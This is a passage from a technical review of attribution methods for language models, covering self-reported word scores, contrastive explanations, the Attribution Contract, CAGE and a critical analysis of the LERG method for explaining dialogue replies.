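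Much of the chain of thought's lead may come from facts about the passage rather than insight into the model. In one example, the reasoning includes the fact that the passage never mentions an "Office of Eastern Medicine", which settles the next question, about when that office was founded. Llama's reasoning also added 18.2 points on average when the reader predicted the other two models, about three quarters of its benefit for Llama itself. Hong and Roth likewise conclude that information about the task accounts for most of the gain.

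It is uncertain how far this carries over to sentiment. A sentence that contains the answer to a question is a natural unit of evidence, but in a short review the top sentence may be the entire text. People may also use explanations differently than GPT-5-mini does. But the failure of single words fits the results for film reviews, where neither LIME nor Anchors clearly helped students predict the classifier's output.

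Highlighting is good at showing readers where to look, and the beer reviews show that this alone can change their decisions, but it does not show what the classifier would do if the text were different. A sentence such as "Without 'not', this review would be 95% positive" at least gives the reader a claim to check. But stating the effect of an edit is not enough. In Hase and Bansal's study, explanations that listed edits leading to the opposite label did not help. Some of those edits produced phrases like "simple in link", which gave students little information about the changes they had to judge. To find out whether the director's name matters, a reader needs to see the same review with a different name.

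## What counts as the output when a model writes text

An attribution score always explains a number, called the target. For a sentiment classifier, the obvious target is the log-odds of "positive" against "negative". A language model produces text, so anyone explaining its output must first choose a number to compute from that text or from the model's probabilities.

The easiest case is a language model that answers "positive" or "negative". The log-odds are then the difference between the logits of the two answers, so a word that raises both logits equally contributes nothing to the log-odds. Explaining a two-label classifier therefore always means explaining why it chose one label over the other, even if the other label is not mentioned. A language model could also have answered "mixed". In "Not good, but charming", "not" and "good" might favour "negative" over "positive", while "charming"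 might favour "mixed" over "negative".

### Asking the model which words decided

Researchers can prompt the language model for scores instead of computing them. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) gave the version of ChatGPT available at the time 100 sentences from the Stanford treebank. For each sentence, they requested a label, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a score between −1 and 1 for every word, with either the label or the scores coming first. They had no access to the logits, so they used the confidence in ChatGPT's response as the target for leave-one-out, LIME and the deletion tests.

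| Prompt and method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Label changes without top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first, leave-one-out | 0.15 | 0.26 | 18% |
| Scores first, LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Scores first, ChatGPT's own | 0.19 | 0.25 | 16% |
| Label first, leave-one-out | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% |
| Label first, LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% |
| Label first, ChatGPT's own | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% |

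ChatGPT's own scores did about as well as LIME's, which took 20 minutes per sentence. But the methods often disagreed about which words mattered, and a test on which very different explanations score equally well may not separate good ones from bad ones. Part of the problem is probably the target, ChatGPT's written confidence, which was a round number that rarely changed. When ChatGPT gave the scores first, deleting a single word left the confidence unchanged for 82.6% of words. One review kept a confidence of 0.80 after the researchers had cut it down to "One of the , movies ." The logits might well have changed even when the written confidence stayed the same.

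ChatGPT's word scores were also round numbers, with fewer than three different values per sentence when it gave the scores before the label. In a favourable review that mentions "a conflicted soldier", it scored "conflicted" −0.5 when the scores came first and +0.8 when the label came first. When Huang and colleagues included sample explanations in the prompt, ChatGPT tended to copy their scores for common words such as "the". This looks more like imitating an explanation than reporting what led to the label.

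Asking for an explanation may also change the prediction. ChatGPT labelled 92% of the sentences correctly when it gave only a label and a confidence, 88% when it scored the words afterwards and 85% when it scored them first. With 100 sentences, these differences are only suggestive.

Later studies of sentiment found similar problems in other models. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* found that the most faithful kind of self-explanation depends on the model. For Llama 2 it was an edit that reverses the label, for Mistral a list of important words, and for Falcon 40B a copy of the text with those words blanked out. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) tested three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The words these models extracted agreed well with human judgement, but did not always describe the model's decision fully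 or accurately. Edits could be more faithful, and one can check them by running the model on the edited text.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked two versions of Tulu-2, a model built on Llama 2, for the one word that mattered most to the sentiment of a tweet. Blanking out that word changed the label for 12% of tweets with the smaller version and 14% with the larger one. Many tweets have no single decisive word. Even blanking out the most influential word, as identified by leave-one-out, changed the label for only 34% of tweets with the smaller version and 30% with the larger one. Few other choices of one word could do better, so the models found a decisive word in between a third and a half of the tweets that had one.

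Doi and colleagues then trained the models to name the words that leave-one-out had found. The rates rose to 30% and 26%, while training on correct sentiment labels left them almost unchanged. Some improvement was likely because the models were both trained to predict the result of a deletion test and evaluated with one. But the larger model also improved by 7 and 4 percentage points on two tasks outside this training, which suggests that it learned more than a list of sentiment words.

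More recent models can give useful explanations in prose. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes-or-no questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models predicted each model's answer for a similar case, with and without its explanation of the first answer. They measured the benefit as

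$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

which is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removed. It ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations written by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than Hong and Roth's results, where much of the benefit came from information about the task. However, in 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The experiment also did not involve sentiment or lists of words, so it does not show whether these models can name the decisive words in a review.

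*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that removal tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. One reason is that a language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, so a label that changes after a deletion might have changed without it. This objection applies less to the tests on ChatGPT and Tulu-2, because both teams set the models to choose the most probable word at every step.

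### One word among tens of thousands

When a language model continues a sentence freely, each step is a classification with tens of thousands of labels. A word has to fit the grammar, the topic and the tone, and an explanation of its logit mixes the evidence for all of these. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Gradient times input gives the highest score to "from". This word helps explain why the next word ends in "-ing", but not why it is "barking" rather than "walking" or "crying".

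Their solution is to choose an alternative, called the foil, and ask why the model predicted "barking" instead. With leave-one-out, the score of input word i is

$$S_i = \big[q(y \mid x) - q(y \mid x_{-i})\big] - \big[q(y' \mid x) - q(y' \mid x_{-i})\big]$$

where y is the predicted word, y′ is the foil and q is the model's output for a word, such as its logit. The first bracket shows how much word i helps the prediction, and the second shows how much it helps the foil. This is the same as applying leave-one-out to the difference between the two logits, so explaining "positive" against "negative" is a special case. For the gradient methods, Yin and Neubig subtract the foil's output before they compute the gradient.

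These illustrative numbers show how the foil changes the explanation. The first three columns show how much each input word raises a logit, and the last two show the contrastive scores.

| Input word | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | "barking", not "crying" | "barking", not "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| stop | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

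"From" has the largest effect on the logit of "barking" but no effect on the choice between "barking" and "crying" or between "barking" and "walking". "Dog" favours "barking" over "crying", and "stop" favours "barking" over "walking", which people rarely ask anyone to stop. Both results match the explanations that Yin and Neubig report for GPT-2.

They tested the idea on pairs of sentences that differ by one word, only one of which is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the last word must be "themselves" rather than "herself" because "teenagers" is plural. They used simple rules to find the decisive word in each sentence, here "teenagers", and checked how highly each method ranked it for GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar model. Contrastive explanations did better than ordinary ones overall. They also mostly beat random scores, while ordinary explanations did not always do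 so. The advantage of contrastive explanations tended to be greater when the decisive word was further from the prediction.

This comparison favours the contrastive methods because each foil differs from the correct word in exactly the feature that the rules are designed to detect. An ordinary explanation that gives a high score to the word just before "themselves" may correctly identify what made "themselves" likely. The experiment shows that a contrast can isolate one reason among many, but it doesn't show that the ordinary scores are wrong.

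In a second test, ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had given a higher probability. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient times input, and 65.6% with the contrastive version. For leave-one-out, the figures were 63.1% and 64.6%. Yin and Neubig report that the contrastive versions were significantly better after allowing for differences between students and between word pairs. But each percentage is based on 800 answers, which gives a margin of error of more than three points, so the true gain could easily be smaller or larger than about 1.5 points. The contrastive version made a bigger difference to the students' opinions, at least for leave-one-out. They called the ordinary version useful 47% of the time and the contrastive version 65%.

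A contrastive explanation depends on the foil, and a model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of possible foils. To test how much the choice matters, Yin and Neubig explained common words against each of 10,000 foils and grouped the foils that gave similar explanations. Many groups made linguistic sense. For the predicted word "he", one group contained "she", "her" and "herself". Choosing "she" or "her" as the foil should therefore make little difference, while a foil from another group can reveal different evidence. To find out why a model called a film "wonderful", one might use "awful" as the foil to explain why the opinion was positive, and "good" to explain why it was so strong.

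### A response as a product of predictions

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It reads the prompt x and everything it has written so far before it chooses the next token. The probability of a response with T tokens is therefore a product:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The logarithm of this probability is a sum with one term per token. Each token is the output in its own term and part of the input in all later terms. At each step, the tokens the model has already written are called the generated prefix.

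Suppose someone asks for a two-word verdict on a dull film, and the model writes "Not good". The probability of "Not" is 50% with "dull" in the prompt and 5% without it. After "Not", the probability of "good" is 80% in both cases. Deleting "dull" therefore lowers the log-probability of the response by log(0.5/0.05), or about 2.3, and the entire drop comes from the first word. An explanation of "good" alone would give "dull" a score of zero and "Not" a high score. That is correct if we treat "Not" as given, but without "dull" the model would probably have written something else.

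The log-probability measures how likely the model is to generate these exact words, so "Not great" would count as a different output even though it gives the same verdict. Another possible target is the value of a scalarizer, a function that turns the generated text into one number, such as a sentiment score.

### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until someone has made five choices:

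- the score, which is the quantity to explain, for example a logit, a probability or a log-probability;
- what is held fixed, meaning the parts that stay in the model's input unchanged while the method varies the rest;
- the output, such as one token or a whole response;
- the process by which the model generates text, for example one token after another, or by gradually filling in a masked text, as some diffusion models do;
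- the eligible features, which are the parts of the input that can receive a score.

Together, these choices form the Attribution Contract. Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The same method, Integrated Gradients, gives a different explanation under each of three contracts:

| Contract | Output | Held fixed | Eligible features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
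| Local next-token | "noir" | nothing | prompt and prefix | mostly "Le chien est" |
| Prompt-conditioned | "noir" | "Le chien est" | prompt | mostly "black" |
| Span-level | whole translation | the translation | prompt | scores for the prompt's part in all four words |

In the first row, "Le chien est" scores highly because it helps predict what comes next, but this doesn't mean that "black" hardly mattered. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of treating scores for the model's own generated tokens as evidence about the prompt. Someone looking for the source of a false statement in a summary could make this mistake. If most of the attribution falls on the preceding words of the summary, those words helped predict the next token, but the source document may still have contributed to the false statement. To find out which part of the document contributed, one would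 have to hold the earlier words of the summary fixed and score only the document.

The contract and the choice of foil are separate decisions, and both affect the explanation of "noir" when a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If the foil is "blanc" (white), the main evidence should be "black". If the foil is "noire", the feminine form, the evidence is "chien", which is masculine. The model wrote "chien" because of "dog", and "The door is black" would have become "La porte est noire". An explanation that holds "Le chien est" fixed would probably attribute little of the masculine ending to "dog", because "chien" already determines it.

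Nguyen measured how much the choices matter using OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, which answered 120 questions from the public dataset Natural Questions Open in at most 16 tokens each. Under the local next-token contract, the generated prefix received 29% of the attribution on average, the question 25%, the general instructions in the system prompt 10%, and formatting tokens 36%, especially the marker at the start of the text. The prefix would probably receive more with longer answers because it would contain more tokens.

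Nguyen then held the prefix fixed and compared the new ranking of the prompt tokens with the old one. The rank correlation was 0.63, and on average only 56% of the top five tokens were the same. Changing the score had a similar effect:

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

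The first row reflects the problem that foils are meant to solve. A token's logit doesn't account for the alternatives, while its log-probability compares it with every other token, weighted by how likely each one is. The last row is more surprising, because a token's probability and log-probability always rise and fall together, and at any single point their gradients rank the input tokens identically. But Integrated Gradients averages gradients over a path, and using the probability gives more weight to the parts of the path where the token is already likely.

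### When the scores do not add up

Integrated Gradients should satisfy completeness, meaning that its scores add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input. This fails on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. As the method moves from the baseline to the input, the router may switch to different experts, which makes the output jump.

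A gradient doesn't capture a jump in a function's value. For example, the function that equals x when x ≤ ½ and x + 1 when x > ½ rises by 2 between x = 0 and x = 1. Its slope is 1 everywhere except at the jump, so Integrated Gradients accounts for only half of the rise.

In 60 of the questions, the sum of the scores differed from the change by a median of 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. (This error can exceed 100% because the sum can overshoot.) When Nguyen made the router keep the experts it had chosen for the real input, the error fell to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. The switching therefore causes much of the problem, but even 17% is far above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend as a check. Short trials on two other mixture-of-experts models gave similar results, and keeping the experts fixed did not make the error clearly low in those models either.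 In a masked-diffusion model, which has no such switching on the path, the error mostly fell as the number of steps increased, but that model differs from OLMoE in many other ways.

The incomplete scores still contained useful information. In tests that removed or restored tokens in order of their scores, they beat random orders for 91% and 78% of the generated tokens. The completeness error was only weakly related to how well the scores did in these tests. Nguyen points out that Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem does not cover Integrated Gradients here, because the theorem assumes completeness, but losing completeness does not make a method any better at predicting the effect of an edit.

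The same errors make the rank correlations harder to interpret. If the sums are this unreliable on OLMoE, some of the disagreement between contracts may come from inaccurate calculation instead of the change in question. Repeating the comparison on a model without experts would help separate the two causes. Nguyen acknowledges that the measurements cover only short answers and one attribution method, and that the contract offers no guidance on which question to ask.

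A deletion test of an explanation should change only the eligible features and measure the score being explained. For a whole response, this means deleting words from the prompt and recomputing the probability of the original response. If the model writes a new response instead, the test no longer measures that score.

### Following influence through earlier words

The prompt-conditioned contract leaves out the route from "dog" through "chien" to "noir". Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, developed a method called CAGE to include such routes. It starts with any attribution method and uses it to score the effect of all earlier text on each generated token. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the scores for each generated token add up to 1. The results form a table A, in which each row shows where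 one token's influence comes from. CAGE then adds up direct and indirect influence:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

I is the identity matrix. A contains the direct effects, A² the effects that pass through one generated token, A³ those that pass through two, and so on. The sum is finite because each token can only influence later tokens.

Suppose "noir" gets 0.3 of its influence from "black", 0.1 from "dog" and 0.6 from "chien", and "chien" gets all of its influence from "dog". CAGE passes the 0.6 on to "dog", which ends up with 0.1 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.7, against 0.3 for "black". The usual approach, which Walker and Ewetz call row attribution, drops "chien" and keeps 0.3 for "black" and 0.1 for "dog", so it ranks the two prompt words in the opposite order.

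They tested CAGE with five attribution methods on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, scoring whole sentences instead of tokens. One test used math word problems with irrelevant sentences inserted between the relevant ones, and measured coverage, the share of relevant sentences that receive roughly equal parts of the attribution. In a problem with four relevant sentences, a sentence counts if it gets between 12.5% and 37.5%. CAGE had better coverage than row attribution in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average and by 134% in the best case, where coverage rose from 0.20 to 0.46. The gains came mainly from methods that remove or replace sentences. With Integrated Gradients on the larger Llama model, coverage fell slightly, from 0.160 to 0.151.

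Coverage is higher for explanations that match what a person would consider relevant, and the measure assumes that the model relied on all the relevant sentences about equally. The paper's summary presents the 40% as an improvement in faithfulness, but the average gains were 11% to 16% in the deletion tests, which measure faithfulness more directly. CAGE did better in all 120 of the deletion comparisons, across three datasets. The comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same models and texts, and some margins are tiny (0.184 against 0.185). Still, such consistency is good evidence that indirect influence matters when a model works through several steps. When the whole response is a single token or sentence, there is no earlier generated text to carry indirect influence, and CAGE is equivalent to row attribution.

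CAGE sets negative scores to zero, which is a serious drawback for sentiment analysis. If a model writes an unfavourable summary of a review despite the word "charming", CAGE can't show that "charming" counted against the summary. Walker and Ewetz say negative values make the sums unstable. They also say that dropping either the zeroing or the rescaling consistently made results worse. Their figures for Qwen 3 8B support this when the underlying method removes sentences. But when it combines attention with Integrated Gradients, results were slightly better without the rescaling (0.346 without it and 0.351 with it, where lower is better).

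The rescaling also means that the prompt always gets all the credit for a generated token. In the example of the false statement in a summary, CAGE would trace the whole statement back to the prompt, even if the model would have written it without the source document. CAGE can show which parts of the prompt had more influence, but not whether the prompt as a whole had much.

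## Explaining a response word by word: the LERG method

Tuan and colleagues modeled their chatbot work on sentiment explanation, which links words in a review to a predefined label. Their method, LERG (Local Explanation of Response Generation), links words in a prompt directly to words in the reply.

Conversational replies are hard to explain for two reasons. First, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ replies of ten tokens, so an explanation method can't compare a reply with every alternative the way it can compare "positive" with "negative". Second, a reply often has no words that match words in the prompt. An explanation of a translation can pair "noir" with "black", but if someone answers "How are you today?" with "Good. Thank you for asking.", no word in the question means "good". The connection is still obvious to a person, and Tuan and colleagues wanted a method that finds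 it.

### A score for each pair of words

LERG deals with the number of replies by considering only one, the reply that a person gave in the dataset. The model writes nothing. It reads the prompt and the human reply up to a certain word, and LERG uses the probability that the model gives to that word. (*TextGenSHAP* (2023) handles the same problem differently, using the few texts that the model's own decoding procedure finds.)

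For a prompt of M words and a reply of N words, the explanation is a table of M × N attribution scores, in which Φᵢⱼ is the effect of prompt word i on reply word j. One version of the method, LERG_S, resembles a Shapley value. It averages the change in log-probability when word i joins a shortened prompt x̃:

$$\Phi_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\big[\log P(y_j \mid \tilde{x} \cup \{x_i\},\, y_{<j}) - \log P(y_j \mid \tilde{x},\, y_{<j})\big]$$

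Here y₍<ⱼ₎ is the part of the human reply before word j, which stays fixed. Suppose the prompt is "How are you?", the reply is "Good, thanks", and only "how" and "you" can be missing. With these illustrative probabilities, we can work out the scores by hand:

| Prompt words kept | Probability of "Good" | Probability of "thanks" after "Good" |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| how | 0.02 | 0.10 |
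| you | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| how, you | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Adding "how" doubles the probability of "Good" if "you" is missing and multiplies it by ten if "you" is present. The score of "how" for "Good" is the average of log 2 and log 10, which is 1.50. "You" gets the same score. For "thanks", "how" scores 0 and "you" scores 0.69. The table of scores therefore links "Good" to both prompt words, although "Good" matches neither.

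The other version, LERG_L, fits a linear surrogate as LIME does. LIME would imitate the probability of reply word j, whereas LERG_L imitates the ratio between its probability with the shortened prompt and its probability with the complete prompt:

$$\Phi_j = \arg\min_{\Phi_j}\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\left(\frac{P(y_j \mid \tilde{x},\, y_{<j})}{P(y_j \mid x,\, y_{<j})} - \Phi_j^{\top} z\right)^2$$

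where z lists which prompt words are present.

### Why ratios

Both versions use ratios or logarithms because the scores have to be comparable across reply words. Suppose that deleting a prompt word changes the probabilities of two reply words as follows:

| | Complete prompt | Word deleted | Difference | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reply word | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Second reply word | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.69 |

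The deletion affects the first word ten times as much as the second when measured by difference, but it affects the second almost six times as much as the first when measured by log ratio, because the second word has lost half its probability. Tuan and colleagues argue that differences favour words to which the model already gave a high probability, since a probability of 0.02 cannot fall by 0.10.

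This is a reasonable argument for a relative measure, but not for the log ratio in particular. In log-odds, the first word falls by 0.81 and the second by 0.70, so the first again has the larger fall. Log-odds also reflect the fact that a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 doubles the chance of some other word. A better reason for using log-probabilities is that they add up to the log-probability of the whole reply, whereas a sum of the words' probabilities has no such meaning.

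The choice of scale also affects the results. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) uses Shapley values to measure how much each word in a prompt influences a Qwen language model's choice between flights. In the median task, words that describe the flights' attributes accounted for 16.4% of the total absolute Shapley value when the target was a probability, 19.1% when it was the log-odds and 24.2% when it was a log-probability.

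### The three properties

Tuan and colleagues require an explanation of a reply to have three properties:

- Unbiased approximation: the scores in the whole table add up to approximately log P(y|x) − log P(y), the log-probability of the reply with the prompt minus its log-probability without it.
- Consistency: if a prompt word affects one reply word more than another in every version of the prompt, its score for that reply word is higher.
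- Cause identification: if one prompt word supports a reply word more strongly than another prompt word does, whatever else is in the prompt, its score is higher.

The first property is completeness for a whole reply. In the example, the four scores add up to 3.69, the logarithm of 40, and the complete prompt does make "Good, thanks" 40 times as likely as the prompt with both words missing. According to Tuan and colleagues, LERG has all three properties, ordinary Shapley values have the last two, and LIME has only the last, provided that an optimal solution exists. Ordinary Shapley values fail the first property only because they add up to a difference in probabilities instead of log-probabilities, so the theoretical advantage of LERG_S over them is due only to its choice of target.

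The scores in the experiments don't have the first property exactly either. To avoid prompts that are too fragmentary, the researchers change at most half of the words at a time, so only one word can be missing in the example. "How" and "you" would then each score 2.30 for "Good", and their sum of 4.61 would be well above the correct total of 3.00.

LERG_L has a more serious problem, at least in its published form. The proofs of the first two properties use the formula for LERG_S, and the linear model in LERG_L has no constant term. If the prompt doesn't affect a reply word at all, that word's ratio is 1 for all four versions of a two-word prompt. The best fit then gives each prompt word a score of 0.67, because without a constant the model can only approximate a ratio of 1 through the prompt words' scores. If another reply word's ratio falls to 0.5 when either prompt word is missing and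 to nearly 0 when both are, each prompt word scores only about 0.5 for it. The reply word that depends on the prompt gets lower scores than the one that doesn't, which violates consistency. Adding a constant to the linear model would fix this, since both scores for the unaffected word would then be zero.

### The approximations in the derivation

Tuan and colleagues derive LERG from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Calculating the divergence would require weighting each log ratio by the model's own probabilities, but they want to use only the probabilities of the human reply, so they replace the model's weights with the probabilities of sampling each shortened prompt. They justify this by arguing that the dataset contains one reply per prompt, so the probability of that reply given the prompt is 1.

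That is true of the dataset, but the model assigns probability to many replies. The replacement also changes what the formula measures. A divergence is never negative, but the remaining average log ratio is negative whenever shortening the prompt makes the reply less likely.

Two later steps are also not rigorous. The divergence uses the joint probability of the prompt and the reply up to word j, but the final formula for LERG_S contains only the probability of word j. For LERG_L, the researchers drop the logarithm because they say it doesn't change the order of the scores. This is true for single ratios but not for averages. If deleting one prompt word leaves ratios of 0.5 and 0.5 in two samples, and deleting another leaves 0.1 and 1, the first deletion does more damage when measured by the average ratio (0.5 against 0.55), but the second does more when measured by the average logarithm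 (−1.15 against −0.69).

These gaps weaken the claim that LERG follows from a general principle. They matter less for LERG_S in practice because, even without the derivation, it makes sense as a sampled Shapley value for the log-probability of a reply word.

### The perplexity tests

The main experiments used DailyDialog, a collection of conversations on everyday topics, and two models trained further on it. One was a GPT-based model and the other was DialoGPT, a model designed for conversation. Their perplexities on the human replies were 12.35 and 11.83, respectively. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word, so a value of 12.35 means the GPT-based model gave words in the human replies a typical probability of about 8%.

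The researchers adapted the deletion tests for classifiers. The necessity test removes the highest-scoring prompt words and measures how much the perplexity of the human reply rises:

$$\mathrm{PPLC}_R = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\Big[-\sum_j \log P(y_j \mid x_R,\, y_{<j}) + \sum_j \log P(y_j \mid x,\, y_{<j})\Big]\Big)$$

where x_R is what remains of the prompt. A value of 2 means that the perplexity has doubled. The sufficiency test keeps only the highest-scoring words, x_A, and measures the perplexity itself:

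$$\mathrm{PPL}_A = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \log P(y_j \mid x_A,\, y_{<j})\Big)$$

The project's code page, *LERG*, lists results for one model, without naming it. (The second set of columns there appears to give the share of the prompt removed, since even random words do worse as it rises. The table here shows the share kept.)

| Method | Necessity: top 10% removed | 30% removed | 50% removed | Sufficiency: top 50% kept | 30% kept | 10% kept |
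|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.07 | 1.23 | 1.44 | 13.18 | 15.37 | 17.84 |
| Attention | 1.03 | 1.18 | 1.48 | 13.47 | 14.97 | 16.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.32 | 1.63 | 12.79 | 14.13 | 16.17 |
| LIME | 1.13 | 1.53 | 1.82 | 12.35 | 13.04 | 14.34 |
| Shapley values | 1.13 | 1.59 | 1.94 | 12.14 | 12.56 | 13.63 |
| LERG_L | 1.14 | 1.56 | 1.86 | 12.01 | 12.59 | 13.89 |
| LERG_S | 1.20 | 1.80 | 2.21 | 11.57 | 11.58 | 12.43 |

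Higher necessity scores and lower sufficiency scores are better. Tuan and colleagues report that LERG_S beat Shapley values without the usual weights by 12.8% on necessity and 5.1% on sufficiency, and that LERG_L beat LIME by 2.2% and 3.4% on the same measures. These differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). Attention was worse than random selection at finding necessary words until half of the prompt had been removed.

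LERG_S clearly scores best, but both tests favor it because they measure the log-probability of the human reply after words are removed, which is what LERG_S averages. Ordinary Shapley values average changes in probability, so they estimate a different quantity. The tests of input marginalization and plain deletion had the same bias. The results do show that LERG_S had enough samples to estimate its target well.

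When the prompt was cut to the 40% that LERG_S ranked highest, the perplexity was 11.44, lower than either model's perplexity with the complete prompt. Tuan and colleagues conclude that the method leaves out words that make the model less certain. This is correct, but LERG_S used the reply to choose the words. If someone answers a long question about a holiday with a remark about the weather, cutting the question down to its words about the weather will naturally make that remark more likely. A chatbot couldn't shorten a prompt this way before replying, because the reply wouldn't exist yet.

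Both tests remove words from the prompt and score the reply as a whole, so they don't check the word pairs that LERG was supposed to find. A method that matched prompt words with the wrong reply words could still do well. To test the pairs, one could delete a prompt word and check whether the reply words that LERG links to it lose the most probability.

The evidence for the pairs themselves consists of a few examples. LERG linked "hot potato" in a reply to a remark about reducing the price of gasoline, and "thanks" to the polite "would like" in a prompt. In a less successful example, it linked "carry" to "bags", "suitcases" and "luggage", when it should have treated "carry-on luggage" as a unit. The researchers point out that such errors could come from either the model or the explanation.

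LERG_S did better than Shapley values on two other datasets: PersonaChat, in which speakers talk in character, and XSum, a collection of news summaries. Scoring phrases instead of tokens gave similar results.

### The user study

For the user study, the researchers took 200 conversations with prompts of at least ten tokens and showed participants only the highest-scoring 20% of each prompt. Participants chose from four replies: the real one, two from other conversations and one from elsewhere in the same conversation. In the sample question, "What would the roses cost me?" becomes "__ roses cost __", and the correct reply is "They are only $20 a dozen." Three crowdworkers answered each question for each method, giving 600 answers per method, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

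| Words shown | Correct answers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 36.2% | 3.00 |
| Attention | 34.8% | 2.81 |
| Gradient | 42.5% | 2.97 |
| LIME | 46.4% | 3.26 |
| LERG_L | 48.0% | 3.24 |
| Shapley values, unweighted | 53.7% | 3.20 |
| LERG_S | 56.0% | 3.35 |

Tuan and colleagues compare the 56% for LERG_S with the 25% that people would get by guessing blindly. The 36% for random words is a fairer baseline, because any fifth of a prompt reveals something about its topic. LERG_S still beats that baseline by 20 points, far more than chance would explain.

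Its lead over Shapley values is only 2.4 points. If we treat the 600 answers as independent, the margin of error is about 5.6 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. The researchers call it significant, but they report p-values only for the perplexity tests. Since every method used the same conversations, comparing the methods conversation by conversation might be more precise. The improvement of "4.4–12.8%" in the paper's summary appears to include this result, because 56.0% is 4.4% higher than 53.7%. LERG_L's gains over LIME in the perplexity tests fall below that range.

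The study measures how much a person can learn about the conversation from the displayed words. "Roses" and "cost" would help someone find the right reply even if the chatbot had ignored both words. The study therefore supports the plausibility of the explanations more than their faithfulness.

### The human reply and the model's own

The main objection to LERG is that it explains a reply the model did not generate. Suppose a chatbot answers "How are you today?" with "Why do you care?", and its developer wants to know why the reply was rude. If the reply in the dataset is "Good. Thank you for asking.", LERG explains the probability of that reply instead. It might show that "how" supports "good", but this would not help the developer.

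Tuan and colleagues explain the human reply because chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so each chatbot reply is only one sample from many, and an early mistake affects all the words after it. This is a fair description of generated text, but it doesn't make the human reply a better target for understanding the chatbot's behaviour. The human reply is also one of many possible replies, and the model may give it a very low probability. Log ratios make this worse, because a prompt word that raises a response word's probability from one in a million to two in a million gets the same score as one that raises it from 40% to 80%. The explanation can then highlight a word that the model would almost never write.

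The human reply is still useful for comparing models, since the text being explained is the same for all of them. *Attribution and Alignment*, a 2023 dialogue study, separates production, meaning what a model writes, from comprehension, meaning how it processes a given utterance. LERG's experiments study comprehension in this sense. To study comprehension, *Attribution and Alignment* uses DeepLift, a method that works backward through the network, partly because it needs much less computation. LERG, by comparison, ran on 1,000 altered prompts per explanation.

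The probability of a human reply can be an insensitive measure even of comprehension. *Probing Commonsense Explanation in Dialogue Response Generation* (2021) gave dialogue models either a valid explanation for a reply or a logically corrupted one. The models gave the reply a higher probability with the valid explanation only 50% to 60% of the time, close to chance, and even gibberish did not change the probability much. The models in LERG's experiments were more sensitive to their prompts, since removing a random half of the words raised perplexity by 44%. But removing a random tenth raised it by only 7%, and the effect of a single word is often likely to be small.

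More recently, *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses the likelihood of truthful and untruthful responses to test language models. It cautions that the result shows a preference between given texts, not what the model would generate.

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, computed attribution scores separately for human translations and for translations that a model had produced. They then fed the scores into a smaller model's attention and measured how closely it reproduced the corresponding translations. In both cases, the scores from attention and Value Zeroing helped most. This suggests that a comparison of methods on human text can carry over to the model's own text. The result doesn't show that the two explanations of one sentence agree, and it may not extend to dialogue,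 because a translator has far less freedom than someone answering "How are you today?"

The objection applies to LERG's experiments more than to its formulas. The software accepts any reply, so a developer could enter "Why do you care?" and get a table of scores for the words the chatbot wrote.

### What later methods changed

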